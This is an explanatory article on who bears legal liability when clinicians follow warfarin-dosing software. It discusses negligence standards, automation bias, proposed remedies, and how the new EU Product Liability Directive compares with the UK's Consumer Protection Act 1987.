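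The concern is not only financial, because even if the hospital pays, the claim depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault. Staff involved in a serious error can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. Many cope by learning from what went wrong, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software gave its advice. Lawton and colleagues expect some clinicians to conclude that switching the software off is safest.

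### How well the argument fits warfarin

The argument is weaker for warfarin than for most medical AI because the clinician often has real control. A nurse who sees the threshold rules can check the suggested dose and question the patient. If she never asks about new medicines and the patient bleeds after taking an antibiotic, it is reasonable to hold her or her clinic responsible, because asking was part of her job.

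To prove negligence, the patient has to show that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard. A bad outcome alone is not enough. Suppose a home meter reads 2.5 when the true INR is 5.6, and a nurse confirms an unchanged dose. If the clinic had checked the meter against a laboratory as it should, few reasonable nurses would have acted differently, so a claim against her should fail. Liability sinks are most concerning when an error could have been caught but was easy to miss, such as one wrong suggestion among hundreds of good ones. Experiments on automation bias suggest that competent people miss such errors, but a court looking only at the one case may find the mistake obvious.

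Lawton and colleagues describe a risk but cite no case in which a court held a clinician liable for following medical AI. Two years later, in September 2026, Hennessy told Managed Healthcare Executive that there is still too little American case law to show how courts will settle such disputes. He added that doctors remain accountable to the state boards that license them, so a doctor could face discipline even if nobody sued.

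American malpractice law also discourages doctors from following a new model when its advice differs from current practice. A doctor who follows the accepted standard of care is usually safe from liability whatever the software recommended, but one who departs from it on the software's advice can be held liable if the patient is harmed. Accepting a program's suggestion of the customary 10% increase therefore carries little legal risk. The learned model by Petch and colleagues often recommends raising the dose by more than 20% at low INRs, and a doctor who agreed would be harder to defend.

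Juries may be more forgiving. Kevin Tobia and colleagues described cases of this type to 2,000 people, and most thought a doctor should not be liable for following an AI's unusual recommendation, even when it injured the patient. Real trials also involve judges and expert witnesses, and most claims settle before a jury hears them.

### Proposed remedies

Smith and Fotheringham, whom Lawton and colleagues cite, propose that clinicians and software companies pay into a shared insurance fund for harm that involves AI, with premiums based on the risk. Patients would then not have to prove who was at fault. But an insurer needs to know how often the software causes harm, and almost nobody has published such figures for warfarin programs. The fund would also have to charge careless clinics more, or they would have less reason to check doses.

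Lawton and colleagues prefer to change what the software shows. It could predict the effect of each option and leave the choice to the clinician and patient. For the patient on 35 mg a week with an INR of 1.7, the modified Hillingdon formula, with tests two weeks apart, gives these predictions:

| Weekly dose | Predicted INR |
|---|---|
| 35 mg | 1.7 |
| 37.5 mg | 2.0 |
| 40 mg | 2.3 |
| 42.5 mg | 2.7 |

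A patient who recently had a bleeding ulcer might choose 37.5 mg with the nurse, and one with a history of strokes might choose 40 mg. The patient and nurse would then make the decision in practice as well as formally, and Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would accept liability for it more readily. They concede that this design may not remove the liability, and the design still depends on accurate predictions.

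Offering a list of options could also make warfarin dosing worse, because much of the benefit of software seems to come from consistency. A list would let clinicians' usual caution about low INRs affect the dose at every visit. Choosing from it would also take longer, which is a problem for clinics that adopted software partly to cope with demand. The design is better suited to decisions that depend heavily on patients' preferences, such as whether to start insulin (Lawton's own example), than to a routine 10% dose change.

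Basile Njei, a doctor at Yale who studies AI, doubts that clinicians must always understand the advice. He told Managed Healthcare Executive that a result that recurs in different groups of patients "doesn't really need to be explainable to be true". INR Online's results in New Zealand and Canada are a modest example of this, because its users could not see its formulas. A good record justifies using a program in general, but it does not help a nurse recognise a patient for whom the dose is wrong. Njei also wants a human to take responsibility for the final decision, which does not answer Lawton's objection.

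Another option is to bring more claims against the hospital itself, for example over poor training. Lawton and colleagues consider such claims possible but harder to prove than claims against the clinician. Claims against the hospital would suit warfarin services well, because the hospital buys the program, chooses its settings and decides how many patients each nurse must dose in an afternoon.

### The new European law on defective products

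Lawton and colleagues also want product liability law to cover software properly. The EU had proposed reforms when they wrote, and has since adopted them as a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive addresses most of the weaknesses that Lawton and colleagues identify in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which applies in England and Wales.

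| Issue | Consumer Protection Act 1987 | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold without hardware | Apparently not a product | A product |
| Updates and learning after sale | Not relevant to whether the product was defective | Relevant while the manufacturer keeps control |
| Proof of a defect in a complex system | Patient must prove it | Court can order the company to disclose evidence and, in difficult cases, presume a defect |
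| Defence that nobody could have known of the defect | Available | Still available, though member states can restrict it |

If an update makes a dosing program round doses up when it should round them down, and a patient bleeds, the patient's claim under the 1987 Act might fail at the outset because a downloaded program is not a product. The patient could claim against the company under the directive without proving that it was careless, and the company could not avoid liability by showing that the program was sound when it was sold.

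The directive gives less protection to a nurse who confirms a bad dose. Patients can still sue clinicians for negligence, which may remain the simpler claim. A company can also argue that its program worked as designed and that the nurse entered an out-of-date dose or ignored a warning. It can then use the confirmation messages and tick boxes it included for safety as evidence against the nurse who clicked them.

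The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a clinic that keeps an older program may still be covered by the old law. The rules do not apply in the United Kingdom, where Lawton and colleagues called for similar reforms.
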